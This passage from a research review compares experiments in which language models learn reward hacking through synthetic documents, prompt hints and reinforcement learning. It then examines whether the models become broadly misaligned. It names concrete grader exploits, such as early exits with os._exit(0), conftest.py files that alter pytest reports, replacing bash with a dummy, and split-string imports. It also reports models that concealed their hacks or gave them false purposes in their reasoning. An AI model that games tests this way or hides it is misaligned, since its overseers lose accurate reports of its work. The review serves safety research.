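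In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny deliberately combined synthetic documents with a prompt hint. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers, then ran reinforcement learning with a prompt that described the exploits. In nearly every run, the model was hacking within 10 to 15 of the 24 steps, sooner and more reliably than with the prompt alone. Because the documents endorsed reward hacking as well as teaching the model about it, the result doesn't show what neutral documents would add to a hint.

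The table gives the misalignment rates that Golechha and colleagues report for the document-trained models that learned to hack. They report rates for four of the eight runs that also had hints.

| Model and seed | Hint in prompt | Original questions | Alignment questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague | MGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | No | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% | 12.8% |
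| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | No | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | No | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | No | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 5.7% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | Yes | 3.3% | 11.5% | 2.0% | 44.0% | 10.1% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | Yes | 4.4% | 10.5% | 3.0% | 71.0% | 14.8% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | Yes | 3.2% | 11.5% | 3.0% | 16.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, seed 2 | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

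As in the hinted runs, each published MGS equals the sum of the four rates divided by six. Dividing by four instead would give scores between 8.6% and 19.3% for the runs without hints.

Frame Colleague dominates the 7B model's scores. It accounts for 84% of the total for seed 1 without hints, which Golechha and colleagues describe as one of their most misaligned models. On the other three evaluations, that run averages 4.0%, the lowest of the four runs without hints, and seed 2 averages 7.0%, the highest. The two runs differed only in their seed, but seed 1 scored 65% on Frame Colleague and seed 2 scored 39%, a gap too wide to be sampling error if each rate comes from 100 samples.

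The no-hack baseline for Olmo 7B also drifted slightly towards misalignment, which made the rise in seed 1's overall score less clearly significant. That baseline trained in an environment with no exploits, so learning to hack can't explain its drift. The rise for Olmo 32B was significant, as was the rise on Frame Colleague for both sizes. For most runs, the researchers evaluated a hand-picked checkpoint from just after hacking peaked. A baseline has no such peak, so if misalignment drifts during training, the comparison may also depend on which checkpoints they chose.

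Olmo 7B had scored only 4.0% and 4.3% with hints and no documents. The higher scores here could be due to the documents, the different starting checkpoint, or the shorter instruction tuning. They can't be due to practice at breaking a prohibition, because the prompt in the runs without hints contained nothing about the exploits.

The prohibition may have mattered in the combined runs, which used the hinted prompt. Olmo 32B gave misaligned answers to 11.5% of the alignment questions, compared with 1.5% after documents alone and 3.0% in the hinted run. Its rates on the two longer scenarios were no higher than in the document-only runs. Golechha and colleagues found their most egregious examples of misalignment in these runs, although the overall scores weren't notably higher, and GPT-OSS 120B's score fell significantly.

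### Misaligned before any reward

After training on the documents but before reinforcement learning, Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B had significantly higher MGS than their base models. By contrast, Anthropic had reported that documents alone did not raise its model's score. Olmo 7B and GPT-OSS 20B showed no significant change.

Golechha and colleagues set out to study misalignment caused by learning to hack, but two of their four models showed some misalignment before receiving any reward. GPT-OSS 120B is the clearest case because it never learned to hack from the documents. If the researchers had compared only the original and final models, they could have mistaken the effect of the documents for an effect of reinforcement learning.

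The documents may not account for the whole increase, because the models also went through a new round of instruction tuning. For GPT-OSS 120B, this tuning came after OpenAI's own post-training and may have weakened its effects. A control with the same instruction tuning but documents on an unrelated subject would show how much of the increase comes from the information about reward hacking.

The disagreement with Anthropic may be smaller than it looks. According to *Shallow Beliefs*, Anthropic tried several collections of documents, mixed with different amounts of ordinary text. It chose a mixture with 1% synthetic documents partly because that mixture caused little misalignment at the start. Anthropic's result therefore shows that the documents don't always cause misalignment by themselves, but it doesn't show how often they do.

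Jose and Stastny saw an even larger initial effect, but almost entirely on one evaluation. After Llama-3.3-70B was trained on their documents, its rate of misaligned behaviour on Monitor Disruption rose from about 0 to about 0.9. They aren't sure why, and they note that critics have called this kind of scenario unrealistic. The rate may have risen because the scenario resembles the documents. It involves a system for detecting faults in an AI model, and the documents describe AI models that find faults in the systems checking them.

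Without Monitor Disruption, the documents raised the model's average misalignment score only from 0.265 to 0.298. This average combines Frame Colleague with eight measures from Petri, a tool in which one language model plays out scenarios with another to look for bad behaviour. Reinforcement learning then had very different effects depending on whether the model had read the documents:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Increase |
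|---|---|---|---|
| Without documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| With documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

When Jose and Stastny trained the document-trained model in an environment with the exploits closed, its misalignment score reached only 0.334. Most of the rise to 0.432 therefore came from learning to hack. But hacking added about four times as much misalignment to a model trained on the documents as to one that wasn't, so a researcher can't correct for the documents' effect by subtracting the score they produce on their own.

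### What else the documents teach

Hu and colleagues found that training on documents can change a model's tendencies as well as its knowledge. The largest model in their main series hacked on 4.7% of a set of generated tasks before training on the documents. This rose to 9.1% after training on documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and fell to 3.5% after training on documents that said Claude never hacked. Neither set contained a demonstration of hacking, so the model seems to have learned from the descriptions how models like it behave and acted accordingly.

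Later training can hide this effect without removing it. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on helpful answers, which left very little reward-seeking in their reasoning. They then trained the models in a simple environment that rewarded hacking. All of the models hacked more, but those trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward substantially more often. A test given just before reinforcement learning, like the ones Golechha and colleagues used, could miss such an influence.

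Documents can also change what a model learns from its own hacking. Jose and Stastny showed this with about 19,000 documents claiming that AI models that exploit loopholes also tend to judge actions by their consequences. Llama-3.3-70B reasoned this way about ethical questions significantly more often after it was trained on the documents and then learned to hack. Neither the documents nor learning to hack had this effect alone.

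If synthetic documents repeatedly describe reward hacking as something misaligned models do, training on them could cause a model that learns to hack to become misaligned as well. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* suggests that documents may lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait, possibly that of a malicious character. This explanation is in doubt because, according to the post, models trained with hints and no documents have also become misaligned. A hint could have a similar effect to the documents, though.

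Golechha and colleagues meant their documents to be neutral about this connection, but neutral documents can still evoke whatever the model already associates with reward hacking. In *Shallow Beliefs*, a model trained on documents that approved of reward hacking defended it when questioned, even under pressure to change its mind, but still became more misaligned after learning to hack. Jose and Stastny suspect that their documents strengthened an association between hacking and misalignment that the model had picked up in pretraining.

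Labelling the documents as fiction is unlikely to solve the problem. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) describes negation neglect, in which a model fine-tuned on documents marked as fictional still treats their main claims as true.

### Diluting the documents

Golechha and colleagues list the lack of ordinary text in their document stage as a limitation. Mixing some in would make the training more realistic, since no developer trains only on articles about reward hacking. It would also help explain the early misalignment. If the misalignment comes from long training on a single subject, the added text should reduce it, but if it comes from what the documents say, it should persist as long as the model still learns their claims.

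Jose and Stastny ran this test on Llama-3.3-70B. Their standard mixture was half synthetic documents and half ordinary text. They also tried mixtures with 10% and 1% synthetic documents, which in the 1% mixture came to only about 1,500 documents. As the share of synthetic documents fell, misalignment before reinforcement learning rose slightly, and Monitor Disruption again accounted for most of it. For this model, the content of the documents seems to matter more than their concentration. However, these documents described reward hacking with approval, so the result may not carry over to the neutral documents used to train Olmo and GPT-OSS.

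To repeat the test on Olmo, the researchers could keep all 70,000 documents and dilute them to 1%, but this would require about 7.5 billion tokens per pass, a hundred times as many as before. They could instead keep the amount of training fixed, but this would leave room for only about 700 documents. The model might then learn the exploits less well, and its base hack rate was already extremely low with the full collection. If it showed no misalignment after reinforcement learning, the reason might be that it had never found an exploit. The researchers would therefore need to measure the model's knowledge of the exploits, its base hack rate and its misalignment at each dilution.

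## Four small coding models at Meta, with and without synthetic documents

In every Olmo and GPT-OSS run that Golechha and colleagues reported, the model received a hint, synthetic documents, or both. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, included a control with neither and tried synthetic documents on four models from other families. (This Hu works at Meta and is a different person from the Hu of Anthropic's document experiments.) They mainly found that when a model that hacks shares its code or plans, other models, including much stronger ones, start to hack too. To study this, they first had to produce small models that hacked.

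They used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 14B, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The problems again came from CodeContests, limited to those labeled "hard" or above, or rated at least 2000 on the competition site Codeforces. This left 1,461 problems for training and 163 for testing. Each model trained for 500 steps of GRPO at a learning rate of 0.000001, a third of the rate in the Countdown-Code experiments.

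The environment has the same three exploits as that of Golechha and colleagues, and almost the same reward. An answer earns 4 points for passing the tests if it contains a complete block of reasoning, and up to 1 more for the layout of that block. The early exit uses `os._exit(0)`, which stops the program immediately, instead of the more familiar `sys.exit(0)`, which raises an exception that the testing software can catch.

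### Confirming a hack with two evaluators

Hu and colleagues graded programs with two evaluators. The leaky evaluator supplied the training reward and was vulnerable to all three exploits. The strict evaluator was vulnerable to none of them and did not affect the reward. A program counted as a confirmed hack if it passed the leaky evaluator, failed the strict one and contained one of the three exploits.

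The first condition rules out failed exploits, such as a conftest.py file with a mistake in it, which earn no reward for passing the tests. The second rules out correct programs that also contain an exploit, which Wong and colleagues had counted separately as attempted hacks. The third rules out programs on which the evaluators disagree for some other reason. This is useful because many of the answers that passed only the flawed checkers in EleutherAI's early runs were honest attempts with bugs.

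Hu and colleagues checked the criterion by reading 400 programs it had labelled as hacks, 200 early exits and 200 conftest.py files. All 400 were hacks, so probably fewer than 1% of the programs it labels as hacks are false alarms. The programs came from the later experiments, in which models had seen hacked code, and none used the object that equals everything.

That check can't reveal hacks that the criterion misses. For example, a program that returns the expected output for each known test would not count as a hack, because both evaluators use the same test cases and the program would pass both.

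### Five framings of one description

The prompted runs started from the released, instruction-tuned models, and the system prompt described all three exploits. Hu and colleagues varied only the framing that followed this description. They asked the model to hack, allowed it to, took no position, forbade hacking, or called hacking a sign of misalignment. These match five of the six framings that Golechha and colleagues had tried on Olmo 7B.

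Hacking increased under every framing in all four models, though the two discouraging framings delayed it and modestly reduced it. Golechha and colleagues saw a similar delay in Olmo 7B, but with only one run per instruction. Their result is unlikely to have been chance, because the delay recurred in these four models.

The share of programs that passed the strict evaluator stayed near zero throughout. Returning stored answers therefore can't have been common in these runs, and honest solutions hardly ever competed with the exploits for reward.

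The prompt described three exploits, but the models mainly used the early exit. It takes one line, whereas the conftest.py exploit requires a second file that correctly alters the testing software's reports. The conftest.py exploit also seemed harder in a separate test, in which Hu and colleagues explicitly told untrained versions of two models to use an exploit. Gemma-3-12B readily produced early exits, but few of the passing programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B were confirmed conftest.py hacks. Because the instructions permitted the exploit, the 14B model probably lacked either a detailed enough description or the ability to write a working file.

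### The same models after reading documents

For the runs with synthetic documents, Hu and colleagues started from the base versions of the four models and trained them on about 47,000 documents, using a method adapted from Golechha and colleagues. They then tuned the models on up to 50,000 ordinary conversations, after removing any that mentioned reward hacks or contained telltale code such as `os._exit`. The prompt during reinforcement learning did not describe the exploits.

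All four models learned to hack. Hu and colleagues show this in training curves but don't list final rates. They examined 491 confirmed hacks from a trained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. If they sampled it as in their other audits, with five answers to each of the 163 test problems, it hacked in about 60% of its answers.

The models no longer favoured the same exploit. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mainly wrote conftest.py files, an exploit it had rarely managed when it was only told to use one. Gemma-3-12B mainly used the early exit, and `os._exit(0)` was usually its entire solution. When told to hack, the untrained Gemma had often written a description of the task or part of a real solution first, and had sometimes labelled the call as a reward hack. Reinforcement learning appears to have removed these additions, which earned no reward.

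Li and colleagues' finding that training favours the more probable of two equally rewarded answers may explain the split. If so, a prompt that describes all three exploits gives every model the same reminder, and training favours the easiest exploit. Without that reminder, the exploit a model learns depends more on what it recalls from the documents. Chance may also have contributed, since an exploit that happens to appear a few times early on gains an advantage. Training each model with several seeds would help separate the two explanations, because an advantage due to chance should change from seed to seed.

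The training prompt may also have favoured conftest.py. The clean prompt that Hu and colleagues print for the finished models includes a statement that pytest, the testing software, automatically loads any extra files before running the tests. If the training prompt also included this statement, it hinted at one of the three exploits without describing it, much as the name `run_tests()` did in Wong and colleagues' environment.

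Qwen2.5-Coder-7B began hacking later and hacked less often than the other models. Its size can't fully explain this, because Llama-3.1-8B is only slightly larger. In the Countdown-Code experiments, by contrast, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack without any demonstrations, while Llama-3.1-8B never took up hacking even after training on them. Llama's resistance was therefore not a fixed property of its architecture or pretraining, which Khalifa and colleagues had suggested as possible causes. How easily a model learns to hack seems to depend on the exploit and on the help the model receives.

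### Reward without documents, and documents without reward

Hu and colleagues made two control versions each of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, one with reinforcement learning but no documents, and one with documents but no reinforcement learning. They report how often 14 other models hacked after reading a few of the controls' passing programs, but not how often the four controls themselves hacked.

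None of the 14 models hacked after reading programs from the reward-only controls. After reading programs from the documents-only controls, they hacked at most 2.1% of the time, and usually not at all. These rates describe the models that read the programs. They are poor evidence about the controls themselves, because a model can hack often without being copied. For example, the fully trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B hacked often, but GPT-5.5 never copied it in an experiment where the two shared a record of their past submissions.

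Both kinds of control model rarely wrote a program that passed the leaky evaluator, so Hu and colleagues gave them extra attempts in order to collect enough examples. Every confirmed hack passes that evaluator, so a model that rarely passes can't be hacking often. Reinforcement learning alone had therefore not made hacking common in either, although the exploits were available and would have earned the reward.

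The Olmo experiments lacked this comparison. For these two models, neither the documents nor the reward alone produced frequent hacking, but the combination did. The documents presumably raised the base hack rate to a level that reinforcement learning could amplify. However, Hu and colleagues ran these controls on only two of the four models. A reward-only run is most needed for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, because it had found an exploit unaided in Countdown-Code.

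"Rarely" also covers a wide range of rates. It could describe a model that hacks once in a thousand answers, which might still learn to hack in a longer run. The chance of learning also depends on how many answers are sampled, and the stated batch size of 64 could refer to answers or to problems. If it refers to answers, a model in the document runs wrote 32,000 of them over 500 steps. If it refers to problems, with 32 answers to each, the model wrote about a million. At a constant base hack rate of one in 10,000, there would be about three exploits in the first case and about 100 in the second.

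The documents-only version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B probably wrote exploits into a few of its programs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked in 0.4%, 1.5% and 2.1% of its own programs after reading three, five and ten passing programs from this control, but never after reading the same numbers from the reward-only control. Golechha and colleagues had also measured a very low but non-zero hack rate in their document-trained models before any reward.

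### When the reasoning leaves out the exploit

Like the Olmo models, these models wrote out their reasoning before the code. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the reasoning behind each confirmed hack into three classes: reasoning that acknowledged the exploit, reasoning that hid it behind what looked like an honest attempt, and reasoning that gave it a false purpose, such as protecting the tests from tampering. The table shows the combined share of the last two classes among each model's confirmed hacks.

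| Condition | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for hacks | 2.0% | 1.3% | 9.0% | 0.7% |
| Prompt permits hacks | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Neutral prompt | 98.0% | 2.3% | 79.7% | 0.0% |
| Prompt forbids hacks | 99.3% | 100.0% | 95.7% | 11.4% |
| Prompt calls hacks misaligned | 99.0% | 98.3% | 40.7% | 10.1% |
| Documents, clean prompt | 30.1% | 30.2% | 99.6% | 100.0% |

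When the prompt asked for or permitted hacks, the models were almost always open about them. The Qwen models almost always concealed their hacks when the prompt prohibited hacking. UK AISI had found that a KL penalty makes reasoning less faithful, but these runs had no KL penalty, so concealment can evidently arise without one.

Unlike the other runs, the document runs had a KL penalty, with a beta of 0.01, so the last row differs in more than the source of the model's knowledge. The penalty can't explain the whole pattern, because concealment by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B fell from 98.0% under the neutral prompt to 30.1%. That model had switched from the early exit to conftest.py, which takes some planning to get working, so its reasoning matters more for earning the reward. This fits UK AISI's view that models can drop an exploit from their reasoning when they don't need to think about it.

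Gemma's concealment rose from 0% under the neutral prompt to 100% after the documents. It used mainly the early exit in both settings, so a longer exploit can't explain the rise. The KL penalty may have suppressed any talk of hacking, or Gemma may have stopped discussing reward hacks once its prompt no longer mentioned them. Running the document setting without the penalty would distinguish between these explanations.

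The concealment rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B after training on the synthetic documents is somewhat uncertain. Claude found concealment in 30% of the 491 hacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 found it in about 35% of the same hacks. A human annotator found it in 24% of a random sample of 150 and agreed with Claude on 93% of that sample. Errors of this size would not change the contrast with Llama and Gemma.

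Hu and colleagues also investigated why Qwen2.5-Coder-7B disguised so many of its hacks. Under the prompt that called hacking misaligned, the model's reasoning gave a false purpose for 61% of its hacks. After training, it still identified the exploits as reward hacks in multiple-choice questions, as it had before, which suggests that it had not forgotten they were cheating. When an open question described the model itself as considering an exploit, it was more likely to answer that the exploit was legitimate or prevented hacking. This tendency existed before reinforcement learning and was stronger afterwards, especially for the early exit. The test covered one model and used only 24 answers for each exploit and style of question, so its results are suggestive at best.

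### What the second set of models adds to Olmo

Including the two Olmo models, six models have now learned to hack from documents and reward without a description in the prompt. They come from four families and have 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the result doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Olmo. It also held with a small KL penalty, which Golechha and colleagues had left out of their document runs.

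All six successful models were trained on the documents before instruction tuning, while the two GPT-OSS models, which failed, were trained on them after OpenAI had finished its own training. This strengthens the suggestion that the order of training matters and may help explain the GPT-OSS failures, but Hu and colleagues did not test this directly, because they never trained a finished assistant on the documents.

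The second laboratory reused much of the first one's design, including the exploits, the reward and the method of generating documents. Its results agree with the first laboratory's, which shows that the finding holds for other models and a different selection of problems. They provide little evidence about exploits that work on only some problems, or about environments where a model has to discover the flaw by reading the task.

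Hu and colleagues did not test for broad misalignment. Hiding a hack in the reasoning is deceptive in effect, but it happens within the task that training rewarded. The other models that copied the hacks were also still writing programs to pass tests, so neither result shows whether the models were broadly misaligned. Golechha and colleagues' evaluations covered behaviour unrelated to programming, such as disrupting a monitoring system or framing a colleague.

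Running those evaluations on Hu and colleagues' models would be informative, partly because the documents repeatedly describe reward hacking as misaligned. Testing the documents-only controls would show how much misalignment comes from reading such claims, an effect that Golechha and colleagues found could be significant alone. The reward-only controls rarely hacked, so testing them would show how much comes from reinforcement learning itself. Isolating the effect of hacking would require also giving document-trained models the same reinforcement learning with the exploits closed.

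## Larger open models that found exploits with no description of them

Model size may help explain why Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B rarely hacked after reinforcement learning alone, but it doesn't seem to be the most important factor. A larger model has learned more tricks and makes fewer mistakes when it tries one. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two much larger models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 (about a trillion parameters), without using synthetic documents or telling the models that exploits existed. Both learned to hack. But Kimi, the larger of the two, was harder to train, and GPT-OSS 20B has since learned to hack in some of the same environments.

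### Coding tasks with many different flaws

Yudelson and Ivanov adapted some existing coding environments and built others themselves. They keep the code private because AI companies might train on public environments without filtering them properly, and these encourage misbehaviour by design. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a smaller model on a subset of them and describe four kinds of task:

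| Environment | Task | How a model can cheat |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Fixer | Fix a bug in a real Python project | Change the test settings so that every test is skipped |
| AE-Env | Rewrite part of a library without using the library | Import the original, which is still installed, and wrap it |
| Bash-IOI | Solve problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics | Exploit the visible test cases, which the model can edit in half of the problems |
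| Synthetic tasks | Write programs that pass tests run from the command line | Overwrite the tests, read the expected outputs, and many others |

The model can make up to 32 tool calls per task, so it can look at files and run commands before it finishes.

In the CodeContests environment that Golechha and colleagues used, three exploits worked on every problem, and a model could memorise one of them. Yudelson and Ivanov wanted hacks that would force the model to think about each task, so they varied how the synthetic tasks were tested. Each test was a command that returned exit code 0 if the program passed, but the tests had nothing else in common.

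That was enough for both models to find an exploit that worked on all the synthetic tasks, which the researchers had thought impossible. GPT-OSS learned to replace bash, the program that runs the commands, with a dummy that always returns 0. The universal exploit hadn't become the dominant hack by the end of training, though the researchers think it might have in a longer run.

### What the two models did

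GPT-OSS found its first exploits easily. On the synthetic tasks, it mostly overwrote test code or data, or read the expected outputs and returned them. In most attempts that ended in a hack, it first considered how to solve the problem, then wrote something like "but we can cheat" and reasoned at length about how to do so.

Kimi also found its first exploits without much trouble, but it hacked less readily at the start, and the researchers struggled to find good training settings for it. It never found a hack in SWE-Fixer. On the synthetic tasks, it mainly hardcoded the expected outputs into its program. Some of its hacks took more planning. In one, it assembled a forbidden import from the separate strings "import" and "lib" to get past a check on its code. However, the researchers never saw it say that it was going to cheat.

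Neither model was trained with a KL penalty, which UK AISI had found makes reasoning less faithful. GPT-OSS's reasoning mentioned its exploits, which fits that finding, but Kimi's didn't, so removing the penalty doesn't guarantee that a model's reasoning will mention them.

Yudelson and Ivanov add that Anthropic reportedly had a very hard time getting Claude to find exploits without documents or prompting, but the remark is secondhand and gives no figures. If the report is accurate, a leading commercial model struggled to do what Qwen3-4B managed in the `run_tests()` environment. Kimi had similar difficulties. A capable model may solve more tasks honestly, or its earlier training may have made it less willing to cheat, and either would make rewarded exploits rarer.

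### Why a curriculum is also a bootstrap

To encourage exploration, the researchers used a curriculum that set which environments the models trained on at each stage. They changed the mix during training because the models mastered some environments sooner than others. Under a method like GRPO, this avoids wasting samples on tasks that the models always pass.

A curriculum can also help a model find exploits that it would otherwise almost never produce. The base hack rate p is roughly the product of two quantities:

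p = a × b

Here a is the share of attempts in which the model looks for a way to cheat, and b is the chance that it then finds an exploit that works. Suppose a is 0.1% and b is 5% in a difficult environment. Then p is 0.005%, and a run of 200 steps with 256 attempts each would contain about 2.6 exploits. Now suppose the model first trains in an easier environment where cheating earns reward, which raises a to 20%. When it moves to the difficult environment, p is 1%, and it produces about 2.6 exploits in every step. Judging by Lyu and colleagues' runs, the model would have a reasonable chance of learning to hack in the second run and almost none in the first.

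The numbers are invented, but they show why a curriculum counts as a bootstrap. The researchers make the exploit more frequent by choosing what the model practises beforehand. A hint mostly raises b, because it describes what to write, but it can also raise a by mentioning cheating.

Unlike a hint or a demonstration, a curriculum supplies no text about the exploit. The model has to produce every hack itself, and only reward changes its weights. The curriculum also doesn't help with a flaw unlike anything the model has practised. Kimi learned to hack elsewhere but still found no exploit in SWE-Fixer, which suggests that being more willing to cheat didn't help it much there, or that its willingness didn't carry over.

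In new environments, both trained models attempted hacks much more often than the originals, including in a chess environment where a model can cheat against a strong engine. In another environment, the researchers expected a model to obtain more processors than it was allowed, but it instead did long calculations before the timer started and reused the results. The models still showed the same limits, however, and failed in environments where the researchers had expected them to hack every time. They often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped, or misunderstood what would earn reward. In one maze task, the model could have found and exploited the file that calculated the reward, but it seldom looked for it.

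Yudelson and Ivanov don't report a run without a curriculum, so its effect on discovery is hard to judge. Since both models found their first exploits fairly easily, the curriculum may have mattered more for the later ones.

### Why GPT-OSS found nothing on CodeContests

GPT-OSS-120B had failed to learn any exploit on CodeContests, even after training on documents that described three. Yet Yudelson and Ivanov list close relatives of those three among the exploits from their own runs, namely an early exit, a change to the test settings and an object that equals everything. GPT-OSS-120B also learned to hack on CodeContests when Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with a hint. It therefore seems unlikely that the model lacked the ability. Something about the runs with documents alone must have kept the exploits too rare for the model to learn.

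Model size can be ruled out as the cause. Khursheed and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B, which had also failed in the document runs, for 50 steps on their subset of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments, with 40 tasks per step and eight attempts per task. They then tested it on programming problems from ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the task so that a correct program can't pass them. Its hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%, averaged over repeated runs, although the prompt told it to stop and report faulty tests.

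Both sizes of GPT-OSS learned to hack in one setting but not in the other. The settings differ in at least four ways that could matter.

GPT-OSS-120B was already unusually prone to cheating when OpenAI released it. In a survey of about 80 open-weight models on 250 hard Python puzzles, it had one of the highest hacking rates. More than 10% of its apparent solutions exploited Python itself, for example by changing how objects behave when compared, while most of the other models hardly cheated. The prompt contained honest worked examples and nothing that suggested an exploit. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment, GPT-OSS 20B also kept cheating unprompted, while Qwen3 32B mostly did not.

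This inclination may come from earlier reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. In every pair, the trained model exploited flaws in its tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was about 300% on the coding tasks and 43% on the others. Part of the gap arose because some models were too weak to carry out the harder exploits before this training. Still, GPT-OSS and Kimi had both been through reasoning training, so some of the exploits they found may have been habits that reward had already strengthened.

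Inclination to cheat can't resolve the puzzle by itself. The document runs started from the same released models, which never hacked in Golechha and colleagues' tests unless the prompt described the exploits. Whatever makes GPT-OSS-120B cheat on Python puzzles evidently had no effect in those tests.

A high starting rate isn't essential either. Khursheed and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-OSS 20B that had first learned a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. Before training in the vulnerable environments, it hacked on 0.5% of the ImpossibleBench programming problems (one attempt in 204). Afterwards it hacked on 52%, more than the model that had never learned the rules. A version that had learned the same rules with a different justification reached 13%, but results varied so much between repeated runs that the researchers don't treat the two as different. When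 they instead trained the first version on ordinary bug-fixing tasks with protected tests, its rate stayed at 0.5%.

In the Python puzzles, the function that checks the answer is part of the problem, so a model that gets stuck can study it for weaknesses. A model with tools can do the same by opening the test files. It can also try an exploit, see it fail and try another within the same attempt. If each try had a 0.1% chance of working, at least one of 32 independent tries would work about 3% of the time. Real tries are fewer and less independent, and these models often gave up after one, so the gain must be smaller. The CodeContests runs appear to have given the model one submission per attempt, and nothing in the prompt drew attention to how the grader could fail.

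Unlike the problems in djinn, many of the synthetic tasks offer several ways to cheat, which raises the chance that a model finds at least one. The most common hacks also resemble ordinary work. A programmer using these tools constantly reads and edits files, and a model that opens a test file to understand a failure can see the expected output there and then copy it. Ordinary work gives a model no similar reason to end a CodeContests program before the tests run.

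The curriculum may have helped the models progress from easy exploits to hard ones, whereas all three CodeContests exploits were present from the first step and none was an obvious starting point. Khursheed and colleagues don't describe a curriculum. If they didn't use one, a curriculum isn't necessary in the environments they chose, though those may have been easier.

Of these, the tools and the visible tests look most important. The same released models behaved differently depending on whether they could see what would check their work, so the model alone can't explain the difference. Researchers could test this by training the released GPT-OSS-120B on CodeContests with no documents, once as before and once with grading code it can read.

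### Frequent hacking, almost no misalignment

Yudelson and Ivanov gave both models the six misalignment evaluations from Anthropic's study before and after training. The scores were about zero except on Monitor Disruption, which Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training. On the questions from the original emergent misalignment paper, misalignment rates were around 1%. Petri showed no significant difference between the original and trained GPT-OSS.

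Khursheed and colleagues likewise found that egregious emergent misalignment stayed near zero in GPT-OSS 20B, but reward-hacking training made their models slightly more likely to take harmful actions in a longer workplace scenario.

Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to produce misalignment on purpose by adding a prompt partway through training that described hacking as profoundly unsafe and told the model never to do it. Hacking dropped briefly and recovered, but misalignment didn't increase, and the models never mentioned the prompt in the transcripts the researchers read. This is some evidence against the idea that disobedience causes the misalignment seen in other experiments, but it isn't strong, because the models were already in the habit of hacking when the prompt was added and trained with it for only about 50 steps.

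The researchers' best guess is that the models learned a set of coding tricks and a mild preference for using them, but not a self-concept as cheaters. A general drive for reward should have improved their performance wherever reward was available, but they improved mainly on tasks similar to their training tasks.

If that is right, the variety of exploits may have kept the models from becoming misaligned. A model with one or two exploits might learn that it is a reward hacker, while a model with many might learn only what to do in each situation. Golechha and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that a wider range of hacks would force a model to learn something more general and so make it more misaligned. Neither account fits all the results. Yudelson and Ivanov doubt that their environments are more varied than Anthropic's, where misalignment was strong.

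The absence of documents and hints may also matter. Llama-3.3-70B did become misaligned in *Shallow Beliefs*, where its prompt called the exploits reward hacks, whereas GPT-OSS and Kimi were given no such label. But unlike them, Llama had no reasoning training, and one commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post suggested that models without it may be more susceptible. Training Llama in an environment where it could find the exploits by itself would help separate the two explanations.

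Yudelson and Ivanov regard their experiment as almost no evidence against the possibility that reward hacking will lead to dangerous models in future. Nearly all of their environments involve software engineering, they may have trained for too short a time or with too few seeds, and a small penalty on long answers may have discouraged the models from exploring. Late in its run, GPT-OSS also began to produce random text in a few attempts. The researchers discarded that part of the run, but the underlying fault could have affected earlier checkpoints.

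Another commenter said that several groups had privately tried to produce emergent misalignment through reward hacking, failed, and published nothing. If so, null results like this one are more common than the published work suggests.

### The same models after fine-tuning on examples

To test whether GPT-OSS and Kimi could become misaligned at all, Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on insecure code, as in the original emergent misalignment experiment. Both models became broadly misaligned. This rules out the simple explanation that no training would make them misaligned, and it shows that the evaluations could detect misalignment.

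In the comments, one reader proposed that Claude has a more consistent character than these models, so a change in how it writes code spreads further into the rest of its behaviour. A reply pointed out that the fine-tuning results don't fit this explanation well, but suggested an untested way to reconcile them. Supervised fine-tuning forces a model to reproduce text it would not have written, which could alter its character however consistent it was. Reinforcement learning works on the model's own answers, so the character it starts with may determine how far the effects spread.

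The learned behaviors also differ, not just the training methods. A model that writes insecure code puts the person who asked for it at risk without telling them, while most of the hacks only cheat on a test. A model might draw worse conclusions about itself from writing insecure code than from cheating on a test, even if it learned both in the same way. To isolate the effect of the training method, researchers would have to fine-tune the original GPT-OSS and Kimi on the hacks that their trained versions produced.

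## Imitation and reinforcement compared on matched samples

The fine-tuning runs on GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 used insecure code rather than the hacks those models had learned through reinforcement, so they can't show whether the training method mattered. A direct comparison would require teaching the same behaviour through imitation and through reinforcement, with about the same amount of data.

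### Copying harmless cheats

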